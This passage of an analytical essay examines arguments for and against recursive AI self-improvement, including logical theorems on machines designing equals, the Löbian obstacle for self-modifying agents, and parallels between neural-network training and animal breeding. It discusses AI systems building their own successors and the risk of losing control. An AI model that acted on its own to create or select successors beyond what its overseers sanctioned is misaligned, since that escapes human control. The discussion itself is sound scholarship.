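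He also considered whether a process that improves a mind by small steps might get stuck at a local optimum. He thought this unlikely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways. Designers can also "hill-leap", or spot a promising kind of mind some distance away and go straight to it. But this takes foresight, so a developer who relies on selection alone can't count on it.

### Does intelligence bring the skill to create it?

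In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that being intelligent does not imply knowing how to make something more intelligent. Olsen quotes his conclusion in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that an intelligence explosion becomes "less plausible" the more we examine its assumptions. Like Chollet, Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals, as de Vries reports in *Until Its Time Comes*.

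Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules this objection out, but anyone who starts from a merely clever machine has to answer it. Brilliant people can rarely explain what makes them brilliant, and they can't reliably pass it on to their students. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks proposed a parody that shows the gap. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers said it was far from clear that anyone could train the first superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 per cent better can make pupils 10 per cent better at teaching. Human brains may limit what any teacher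 can achieve. AI developers don't face that limit, since they can change a system's structure as well as its training.

Chiang's objection is strong against the claim that a mind can design its equal, but much weaker against the claim that it can select for one. An AI system that selected its successor would need enough computing power and a reliable way to recognise improvements, but not a theory of intelligence.

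### Does an engineer need a model of the mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that people will create a human-level AI in the first place. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argue that an artificial general intelligence is impossible because it would have to behave as people do in conversation. They claim that this behavior can't be modeled mathematically, and since programs carry out mathematical models, no program can behave that way.

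Landgrebe and Smith base the opening claim on the nature of complex systems, such as organisms and the weather. These systems exchange energy with their surroundings, their parts depend on one another, and the range of states they can be in keeps changing. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a machine's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. They don't claim that the mind is more than physical. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they accept that a computer might simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state, but they say nobody could obtain these for roughly 10^26 interacting particles and an environment that constantly affects them.

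Chalmers's emulation would not need that much detail, because it only has to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. His "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were that engineers could simulate cells and their connections very well by the end of this century, and might need another century or two for the remaining brain structure, the body and its surroundings.

Natural selection raises a more basic difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith, because it produced human brains without any model of them. Training a neural network doesn't require anyone to write down a model in advance either. They reply that a network learns from past data, and that success on past data doesn't guarantee future success when the world keeps changing. They illustrate this with a gamble that is equally likely to multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a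 large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about 130 times the stake, but the typical player has only about half of 1 per cent of the stake left. Mathematicians call such a process non-ergodic, because the average across many players differs from what one player experiences over time. Landgrebe and Smith think that human life is non-ergodic too, so that no sample of past behaviour is an adequate guide to what people will do next.

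This shows only that a trained system may fail in new conditions. People also learn from a limited past. Natural selection kept the brains that worked in ancestral environments, yet people with those brains later walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky's MIRI reply attributes this to what the Moon and the Earth have in common. Past experience can prepare a mind for new conditions if enough stays the same.

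Landgrebe and Smith list "evolutionary character" among the marks of a complex system, so on their premises a faithful simulation of evolution should be as impossible as one of the brain. But a breeder needs only variants and a way to choose between them, not a simulation of evolution. Arkady Plotnitsky, another critic of Chalmers, had suggested that evolution might be too complex to reproduce artificially. Chalmers answered that an artificial process has to resemble evolution only in producing an intelligent system, and may take a quite different route. He conceded that the complexity of evolution, and the chance that we were extraordinarily lucky, made the argument from evolution less secure than the one from brain emulation.

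Landgrebe and Smith chose conversation as their example in 2019, and it now counts against them. Engineers have since trained language models that hold long conversations, without first finding a mathematical theory of dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such systems are partial models of a complex system, but deny that they capture human cognition as a whole. They also distrust benchmark scores, citing OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had kept failing. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems, and signs that models had seen some of the answers during training. Scores on that benchmark could therefore be too high, because models may have seen answers, or too low, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. That is a reason to distrust the benchmark, but it doesn't support a claim of impossibility.

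### One AI or thousands of copies

Chollet compared one AI with one person, but AI developers are considering groups of AIs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, mostly through AI. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to take over the whole research process. Thousands of copies that share their results and tools resemble Chollet's civilisation more than his single brain. His argument gives no reason to think such a group would fail, since he believes large groups with good tools can build AI.

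Yudkowsky warned that people don't combine their intelligence well. In the game Kasparov versus the World, Kasparov beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves on an online forum. Like Good, Yudkowsky blamed the slowness of human speech, and slow communication would hamper copies of an AI much less. But chess is also hard to divide among people, because the whole team has to agree on each move. AI researchers can run many experiments separately and compare the results afterwards.

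Chalmers thought that speed and numbers might be enough even if no one could improve on the human level. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, which would mean working about 158 million times as fast as the whole project. But the Manhattan Project also had to enrich uranium and build reactors, and faster thinking would not have sped up every part of that work.

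Suppose 2,000 people, each working 1,800 hours, build a human-level AI in a year. A copy of that AI working around the clock at human speed would put in 8,760 hours a year, so about 410 copies could supply the same labour. The copies would still need the computers on which those people ran their experiments.

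## Do mathematical theorems forbid a mind from designing its equal?

If mathematics ruled out designing an equal mind, no number of copies would help. Samuel Alexander, a logician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has proved a theorem that seems to show it does. He published it as evidence against an intelligence explosion in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) and explained it more simply in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020).

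The theorem concerns a machine, X, that creates another machine, Y, without help. Both are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true. If X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, then Y scores lower than X on a measure of intelligence that Alexander devised.

### Programs that print programs

Alexander wanted a simple description of a machine that can make machines like itself. He defined a set of programs all at once, calling them Intuitive Ordinal Notations, or notations for short. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. "A program that prints programs" would not be enough, because the printed programs might print nothing useful, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" has the same flaw one generation later.

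The simplest one, P₀, stops at once and prints nothing, so it cannot break the rule. P₁ prints the text of P₀, and P₂ prints the text of P₁. A notation's rank is the smallest number above the ranks of everything it prints, so these three have ranks 0, 1 and 2.

Another short program, P_ω, prints P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on for ever. It prints a text, wraps that text in one more print command, and repeats. No finite number is greater than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so P_ω needs an infinite rank, which mathematicians write as ω (omega).

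These ranks are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. A program that prints P_ω has rank ω + 1, and a program that prints that one has rank ω + 2. Someone who sees the pattern can write a program that prints the whole series and has rank ω·2. Further patterns lead to ω², to ω^ω, and to an ordinal called ε₀, which equals ω raised to the power ε₀. Alexander thinks that each of these leaps takes creativity and an ability to generalise, because repeating the previous method isn't enough. No machine can print every notation, because a program that did so would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself and rank above itself.

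A machine's score is the smallest ordinal above the rank of every notation it knows to be a notation. Alexander uses "know" in an idealised sense. A machine knows a fact if the machine would eventually state it when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows, and it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

### The proof

Suppose that X has made Y, knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful.

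1. If someone told Y to spend eternity listing notations, Y would produce some list, L. Since Y is a machine, there is a program P that prints exactly this list.
2. X can write P because it knows Y's code. It only has to paste that code into a program that simulates a machine obeying the order. It doesn't have to run the result.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything on L is a notation.
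4. A program that prints only notations is a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. The rank of P is the smallest ordinal above the rank of everything on L. That is also Y's score.
6. X's score is above the rank of every notation it knows, including P. So X scores higher than Y.

For example, suppose Y can recognise P₀, P₁, P₂ and all the later programs in that series, but nothing higher, so Y scores ω. X can write a program that prints the whole series, and this program has rank ω. X therefore scores at least ω + 1.

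If X makes Y, Y makes Z and so on, each knowing the next one's code and that it is truthful, the score falls with every generation. The scores are ordinals, which can't keep falling for ever, so the series has to end. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, that no organism can fertilise itself for unlimited generations without an occasional cross. He points out that even someone who rejects his measure of intelligence has to accept that the series ends, because that conclusion doesn't mention the measure.

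The sequence may still be very long, however. It can descend from ω to any finite number, such as a billion, which leaves room for another billion generations. The theorem therefore puts no practical limit on the number of machine generations.

### What the score leaves out

Alexander accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and says that a name like "mathematical-knowledge-level" might suit his measure better than "intelligence". The score also ignores speed, since it counts everything a machine could work out in unlimited time. Y may be so much faster than X that X could never simulate it in practice. Y could then do better than X on every test of programming or research that anyone had time to run, and still have the lower score.

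Alexander thinks later generations might look more capable even as their knowledge degenerates. He compares this to a mathematical game in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads, but always dies eventually if the player keeps cutting. In AI development, though, the apparent growth could be what matters, because a company that wants a better AI researcher has no reason to care which machine would list higher ordinals if it ran forever.

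Y can also learn after X has made it. Alexander replies that at any given moment Y has made only finitely many observations, so someone could tell X what they were and the proof would work again. But X would then have Y's experience as well as its own, and without Y's experience it could fall behind. In one of Alexander's examples, a machine accepts that ε₀ is an ordinal because it trusts the mathematics professor who told it so. If Y has a good professor and X has none, Y may come to know higher notations than X. Turing's proposed child machine and Samuel's checkers program were both meant to learn this way, from a source beyond their makers' knowledge.

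### Copies, partners and dice

A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, and the copy is its equal by any measure. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because X can't know that the copy is truthful. If X knew that, it would also know that it was truthful itself. X could then write a program that printed X's list of notations, recognise that program as a notation, and add it to the list. The program would then be on the list it prints and would have to rank above itself, which is impossible. The logician William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that no idealised machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

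So X can make its equal by copying itself, and it lacks only a proof that the copy never goes wrong. Alexander's theorem therefore limits what a maker can know about its product rather than what it can make.

Makers who work together can partly escape even this limit. Suppose X and another machine, W, write Y together, and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y. But neither knows all of Y's code, so the proof fails at the second step and Y may score higher than either of them. However, if a single machine had made both X and W and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y would still score lower than that machine. Partners with separate origins have an advantage here over thousands of copies of one system.

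Alexander speculates that people who want robust AI should therefore build many different kinds. He suggests that people who fear losing control might prefer to build only one, since a single AI would be limited in what it could produce. But building only one would give little security, because that AI could still make a faster successor, or one that it hadn't proved truthful.

Randomness alone doesn't help X, although Ashby hoped that a random source would supply what a designer's judgement had excluded. Suppose X chooses among six possible machines by rolling a die and never sees the result. If X knows that the machine it has built is truthful, it must know that all six are, because any of them could be the one it built. Each of the six therefore scores lower than X, including the one the die picked.

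### Giving up the guarantee

X can escape the theorem by building Y without knowing that Y is truthful, as happens in selection. A developer who tries a million variants and keeps the one with the best test results has not proved anything about what that variant will say next. The third step of the proof therefore fails, and the theorem does not limit the winner's score. This holds whether the developer generates the variants at random or by working through a list.

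The same is true of today's AI systems. Developers have the complete code of a neural network, a very long file of numbers, but nobody can prove from it that every statement the network produces is true. Language models make mistakes, so they aren't truthful machines in Alexander's sense and the theorem doesn't cover them.

Design can escape in the same way, because a designer has to predict that something will work but doesn't have to prove it. An engineer who understands Y well enough to be 99 per cent sure that it is truthful has designed it in the ordinary sense, even though she doesn't "know" this in the sense the theorem requires. Alexander has ruled out a much stricter kind of design, in which the maker knows the whole code and is mathematically certain that the product will never believe anything false.

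Evidence from tests can be strong without reaching that standard. If Y failed three tasks in every thousand, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of a thousand randomly chosen tasks. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that Y fails less often than that. But no number of passes shows that Y never fails, and the result applies only to tasks like those tested.

### Gödel's empirical certainty

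Kurt Gödel, whose incompleteness theorems underlie much of this work, had already recognized that a mind could have an equal without being able to prove it. He proved in his second theorem that if a system of rules can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that the rules never lead to a contradiction, it can't prove its own consistency.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel applied this to a machine whose rules produce exactly the mathematics that people can prove. If we were certain that all its rules were correct, we would know that they were consistent, which the machine can't prove. The machine then wouldn't be our equal, because we would know something it couldn't produce.

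Gödel left open whether such a machine could exist, but concluded that we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. In a passage quoted in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011), he wrote that its correctness "could at most be known with empirical certainty", from a sufficient number of instances. The philosopher Hao Wang later recorded a similar remark, which appears in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018). Gödel told Wang that a computer might be equivalent to our mathematical intuition, though he thought this highly unlikely for other reasons. If one were, he said, we either wouldn't know its exact specification or wouldn't know that it works correctly.

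A developer who selected such a machine could use it for years, check thousands of its proofs and never find a mistake. She would have good reason to believe it was her mathematical equal, but she could not prove it.

### Some machine, but which one?

The philosopher John Lucas drew a stronger conclusion from Gödel's work. He argued in 1961 that minds can't be machines, because for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, we can find a true statement that the machine can't prove.

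Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), objected that Lucas can find this statement only if he knows the machine's program. Someone who sees only what comes out of a closed box may have no way of working out the program inside. The same could be true of our own minds. "If I am a Turing machine", Benacerraf wrote, "then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one." (A Turing machine is Turing's mathematical model of a computer.)

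Benacerraf also showed that the problem doesn't depend on recognising the program as one's own. Suppose he is a machine, and someone shows him another machine with the same program, written out for him to read. He can't prove both that this machine can do basic arithmetic and that he can prove everything it proves. If he could, he could prove its consistency. The machine has the same abilities, so it could prove its own consistency too, which Gödel's theorem forbids. An engineer who wrote out a program exactly matching her own mathematical ability would be in the same position.

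Reinhardt and another logician, Timothy Carlson, later made this precise. They considered an idealised mind that knows every truth of logic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, is never wrong, and knows what it knows. Koellner sets out their results about three claims:

- The mind is equivalent to some Turing machine. Reinhardt proved that this is consistent with the assumptions.
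- The mind knows that it is equivalent to some Turing machine. Carlson proved that this is consistent too.
- There is a particular Turing machine that the mind knows it is equivalent to. Reinhardt proved that this leads to a contradiction.

Someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle has won without knowing which. Let K be everything the mind can prove and F_e everything that machine number e can prove. Carlson's result allows the mind to know that K = F_e for some e. Reinhardt's result rules out the mind knowing, of any specific e, that K = F_e. Neither Reinhardt nor Carlson showed that the mind is a machine, only that the assumptions don't exclude it.

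The philosopher Stewart Shapiro made the same point as Gödel about evidence. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Shapiro, 2006), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he wrote that he couldn't prove he was any particular machine, but might have very good inductive evidence that he was.

### Are minds more than machines?

The limits so far concern proof, but another argument concerns computation. In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012), the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that machines can't reach the human level by any method. His key step is that no Turing machine can write a program that computes more than Turing machines can. If it could, it could run the program itself and compute something Turing machines can't. The same limit applies to every later generation of programs written by programs. If human minds are beyond that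 limit, no such series of programs can reach the human level.

The step about programs is correct, so the argument depends on whether human minds can do what no Turing machine can. If they can, selection is no better than design, because breeding programs only produces more programs. If they can't, the argument is no obstacle to either method.

The best-known support for Bringsjord's premise comes from the Gödelian arguments of Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Koellner replies that they would need to know, for every system of rules, whether it is consistent. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If we add it to the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, the resulting system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was. Someone who could always tell whether a system was consistent could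 settle every problem of this kind. Claiming that the human mind has this ability assumes from the start that the mind surpasses machines.

Koellner's objection goes beyond the particular arguments of Lucas and Penrose. Reinhardt's result shows that the assumptions about the idealised mind are consistent with the mind being a machine, so nobody can derive the premise from those assumptions alone. Proving it requires extra assumptions or a different framework.

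*Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020) describes two replies Turing made to an early form of the Gödelian objection. He first noted that people who raise it simply assume that the human intellect doesn't share the limits of machines. He then granted that a person might see the truth of a statement that a particular machine couldn't prove, but said that there was no question of "triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines" and that another machine might be cleverer than that person.

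Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine. He thought it keeps developing and might go on finding stronger axioms by a method no machine follows. But he admitted nobody had yet turned this into a well-defined procedure. Turing also thought minds develop, as Sieg points out, and he wanted to build machines that would learn and show initiative too. The premise remains possible, but none of these arguments establishes it.

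### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff met a related problem when they tried to describe an AI that could safely rewrite itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), they considered an AI that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goals. Before it could build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, it would have to prove in general that any statement the successor proves is true, because it can't foresee every proof the successor will find.

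Löb's theorem prevents this. A consistent proof system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. If it could prove that conditional for "0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. Fano and Graziani use the same theorem in their version of Gödel's argument.

The AI could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but each later successor would need a still weaker one, much as Alexander's scores fall with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle. They saw it as a flaw in this way of describing AI, not as a reason to think that no AI can improve itself.

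The obstacle arises because the AI requires a proof before it acts. An AI that chose its successor by testing candidates would not need to prove that the successor's reasoning was sound, but it would have to accept some risk that the successor would act on a false belief. That risk could grow over many generations.

### Predictors that nobody can verify

Shane Legg found another limit in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered predictors, programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence an n-bit program can generate must itself be at least about n bits long, even when compressed as far as possible.

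This is because, for any predictor, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. A short predictor therefore always fails on some fairly simple sequence.

Legg then showed that any given system of axioms can be used to prove how powerful a predictor is only up to some level of power. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one about a very powerful predictor, and then print that predictor. This is impossible, because the program would be a short description of the predictor, and very powerful predictors have no short description.

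This is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive a powerful mind from a compact theory of intelligence. But Legg's theorem also allows powerful predictors to exist, and a developer may be able to obtain one without proving how good it is. Training can add information from the data to a network, including information the developer's theory never contained. Hardness results about learning address the separate question of how hard it is to find a good predictor this way.

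### Can an AI certify that it is general?

A more recent theorem concerns whether an AI can check its own progress. Majumdar (2026) argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that no computable procedure can reliably certify that an AI system is general, even when an AI is judging itself or its successor. He concluded that any plan for recursive self-improvement that relies on such certification is ill-posed.

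Majumdar defines generality relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and computing power. Among other things, he requires the system to score above some threshold on all but a small fraction of the tasks. His proof relies on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can examine arbitrary programs and always decide correctly whether their behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

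The standard argument for Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it is general. For any program M, we can build an AI system that first runs M and then, if M stops, behaves like a system known to be general. This system is general only if M stops. A perfect certifier of generality could therefore determine whether any program will ever stop, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

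The argument doesn't fit Majumdar's own definition well. His systems have to work within a fixed budget, so one that waits forever for M to halt doesn't qualify, and a certifier can discover this by running it until the budget runs out. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, the certifier could in principle try them all, although with real AI systems this would take far too long to be practical.

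Even if the theorem holds, it rules out only a certifier that gives the right answer for every possible system, which a developer doesn't need. She can choose a system whose behaviour she can analyse, or use a certifier that sometimes returns "don't know". She can also rely on tests, and Majumdar accepts that a system may improve its measured performance on the tasks it encounters.

Majumdar's point about the choice of tasks is more useful to someone who selects AI systems. Suppose a system counts as general if it succeeds on at least 95 per cent of tasks, and it succeeds on exactly 95 per cent. If the tasks it fails on become even slightly more common, it no longer qualifies, although the system itself has not changed. An AI that picks its successor by test scores can therefore pick a worse one if the mix of tasks in the test differs from the mix in the successor's work.

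## Is training a neural network design, evolution or breeding?

Most of these theorems don't apply to a developer who picks an AI system by its test scores, but people disagree about whether developers get their systems that way. Some say engineers design AI, while others compare its training to evolution, breeding or growing a plant. They are often describing different parts of the same process, because people write some parts of an AI system and a computer finds the rest.

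### What people write and what training finds

Before training a neural network, people write its architecture, which specifies its calculations and their order. They also write a rule for changing the network after each batch of examples. They choose the examples and a score or reward that measures how well the network has done. The essential code for a small language model fits in a few hundred lines, and an engineer can explain what each line does.

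Training then finds the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does with its input. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Nobody at Meta chose these numbers one by one, and nobody can say what most of them are for.

In its simplest form, gradient descent changes each weight, w, by this rule:

new w = w − η × gradient

The gradient is how fast the error rises as the weight w increases. η (eta) is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign makes the weight move in the direction that reduces the error.

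Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)², so the best value is 3. The slope of this error is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0, the slope is −6, and with η = 0.1 the new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The error falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so after 20 steps w is about 2.97. The rule uses only the slope at the current point, so nobody has to know the best value in advance.

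Training can fail if the learning rate is badly chosen. With η = 1.1, the first step takes w to 6.6 and the second to −1.32, and every step leaves it further from 3. Developers often find a good rate by trying several, so even the part that people write involves some trial and error.

A language model predicts text one word or piece of a word at a time, and its error is large when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. A method called backpropagation works backwards through the network from this error to calculate the slope for every weight at once. This takes only a few times as much computing as running the network once. Finding the slopes for Llama's weights by changing one weight slightly at a time would take 405 billion runs, plus one more for comparison.

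### The breeder's equation

Breeders have a formula of their own:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average. Heritability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation between animals that parents pass on to their offspring. The response is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

For example, if a herd averages 100 on some test and a breeder chooses parents that average 110, the selection differential is 10. If the heritability is 0.3, the response is 3, and the next generation averages 103. The parents' other seven points came from luck, upbringing or combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up, so the offspring don't inherit them. The breeder doesn't need to know which genes produced the three-point gain.

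Breeding from animals that score high on a trait achieves little if they don't pass the trait on. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes an experiment in which Rundquist bred rats for how much they ran in a revolving drum. For four generations he mated the most active rats together and the least active together, regardless of ancestry. The two groups hardly separated. Fourth-generation males averaged 143,000 turns in 15 days in the active group and 129,000 in the inactive one. Once he bred within family lines, the averages were 141,000 and 31,000 in the next generation, and 123,000 and 6,000 in the twelfth. Apparently, a rat's own score had been a poor guide to how active its offspring would be, and its family's record was more reliable.

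The breeder's equation can be rewritten to resemble the rule for gradient descent. Suppose the scores in the imaginary herd have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. With a selection differential of 10, each extra point then raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent of the average. The heritable part of the variance is 0.3 × 100 = 30, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the same response of 3 points. The 0.1 is a slope, like the gradient, and the heritable variance corresponds to the learning rate.

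Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent in general is a form of evolution. Given a few assumptions, he writes, the expected change in any trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness, and backpropagation is a vastly more efficient way to calculate that change. But a developer can set the learning rate at will, whereas the speed of breeding depends on heritable differences among the animals, which a long programme can use up.

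### How the processes differ

Natural selection, breeding and gradient descent differ in where their variation comes from, who sets the criterion and how much each test reveals.

| | Natural selection | Breeding | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the reshuffling of genes | The same, but mostly differences already present in the stock | Random starting weights, then calculated changes to a single network |
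| Who sets the criterion | Nobody | The breeder | The developers |
| What a test reveals | How many offspring an organism leaves | How an animal scores on the chosen trait | Which way to move every weight, and how steep the slope is |

The last row shows the biggest gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, estimate it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say natural selection could add only a handful of bits of information to our ancestors' genes in each generation. Everything had to fit into 3 billion letters of DNA, or about 750 megabytes. Llama's weights take up more than a thousand times as much space.

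By Ashby's measure, a breeder who keeps the best quarter of her animals supplies two bits of information for each animal she keeps. In training, a batch of text yields a separate slope for each of Llama's 405 billion weights. Together these slopes carry far more than a few bits, though they are not 405 billion independent facts, because a batch can't supply more information than its text contains.

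Natural selection also has the advantage that it can change how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent only adjusts numbers within an architecture that people have fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallow to them. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers of about four operations each, so it can take only about 500 steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. Their "wild guess" was that such a model relies on a huge collection of fairly shallow patterns.

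A model can reason for longer if it writes down intermediate steps and reads them back, as later "reasoning" models do. By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares already found AI systems less shallow. Adjusting the weights could not have lifted the limit of 500 steps, but people avoided it by changing how the models worked.

### Rats that were good at one maze

Most breeders select for traits they can weigh or count. A breeder selecting for mental ability has to rely on a test, as AI developers do. Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, began such an experiment in 1927. According to Hall, he started with 142 unselected rats. Each rat ran 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the number of times it entered a blind alley. Tryon mated the best rats from the best litters with each other, and did the same with the worst rats from the worst litters.

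By the seventh generation, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" strains barely overlapped. Tryon had bred a large difference in a complicated behaviour without identifying any of the genes involved. He continued selecting until at least the eighteenth generation, with little further effect.

He measured the rats' performance carefully. A mechanical device delivered them to the maze so that nobody had to handle them, and an electric recorder counted their errors. In *Individual Differences* (1942), he recommended taking two comparable measures of every animal to check that a difference between a good learner and a poor one was consistent.

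This care helps to answer a doubt raised by a later experiment. In 1963, Rosenthal and Fode gave psychology students ordinary rats and told them that some were bright and others dull. The students reported that the "bright" ones learned better. Gizmodo describes the differences as clear, while the overview *Tryon's Rat Experiment* calls them small and barely significant. Either way, the students' expectations could have influenced how they handled and scored the rats, a risk that Tryon's machine greatly reduced.

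A consistent test can still measure something other than what the breeder wants. When another psychologist, Krechevsky, put seventh-generation rats in a box with an unsolvable problem, the brights tried choosing by position and the dulls by what they saw. Tryon reported that the brights were more upset than the dulls outside the maze but less upset inside it.

Lloyd Searle tested both strains on various other tasks in the 1940s. His results are usually taken to show that the brights had no general advantage in learning, and that the strains differed largely in motivation and emotion, such as their interest in food and their fear of the equipment. Gizmodo mentions a study that similarly concluded that the dull rats didn't care about the task. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* agrees that the gain was mostly specific to running mazes and did not extend to general intelligence.

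Even the skill in mazes may have been narrower than it sounds. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 analysis of many maze experiments, points out that a rat could solve Tryon's maze without a mental map, by memorising a sequence of left and right turns or perhaps by following the smell of earlier rats. When Edward Tolman gave the two strains a chance to take a shortcut, which does seem to require a map, about as many dulls as brights took it.

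Breeding can also change traits that nobody measured. Hall bred one strain of rats for fearfulness and another for fearlessness, judging them by whether they defecated or urinated during two minutes in a brightly lit enclosure. The fearless strain was also more aggressive. When Hall and a colleague put pairs of rats together, 15 fearless rats started 326 attacks and 15 fearful ones started 68.

### Fish with bigger brains

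A team of biologists in Sweden bred guppies for a physical trait, brain size, to learn whether ability would increase with it. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes how the team set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each. Nobody can weigh the brain of a living guppy, so the researchers let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They ranked the parents by brain weight relative to body length and bred the next generation from the offspring of the top and bottom quarters.

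After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 per cent between the breeding lines, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. All three populations responded quickly and in the same way, which suggests that the useful genetic variants were already present in the original fish and that the breeders could select among them without waiting for new mutations.

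*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained female guppies were better at learning whether a card with two symbols or one with four marked the side of the tank with food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) later reported that, in benign conditions, large-brained guppies had lifespans 22 per cent shorter than small-brained ones, when relative brain size differed by 12 per cent.

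Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, doubted that the test showed better thinking. For example, large-brained fish might have been hungrier and so had more practice with the cards. Kotrschal and colleagues answered that the fish got no food outside the trials and that all of them ate every day. In a separate check on 24 females, they found no significant difference in how readily the two groups ate. A sample that small could miss a modest difference, though the difference they saw was in the opposite direction to the one Healy and Rowe suggested.

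Further tests gave mixed results. In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues put a female at the end of a maze, because males are hard to motivate with food, and large-brained males learned the route faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020) reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females learned when the rewarded choice kept switching. The large-brained lines had 11.9 per cent more neurons by the fifth generation, but whether this physical change helped depended on the task.

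### Grown, not crafted

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers "grow" modern AI without understanding it. They argue that the code engineers can read is only the machinery that adjusts the AI's numbers, not the AI itself. AI experts know a great deal about this machinery, mostly from experiments. They may object when someone says that nobody understands AI, because they take it as a remark about the training process. But Yudkowsky and Soares think very little is known about how the finished network works inside.

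AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which a gardener can do without knowing much about DNA. The comparison is weak because a gardener starts with a seed that already contains the instructions for growth, whereas AI developers write those instructions themselves.

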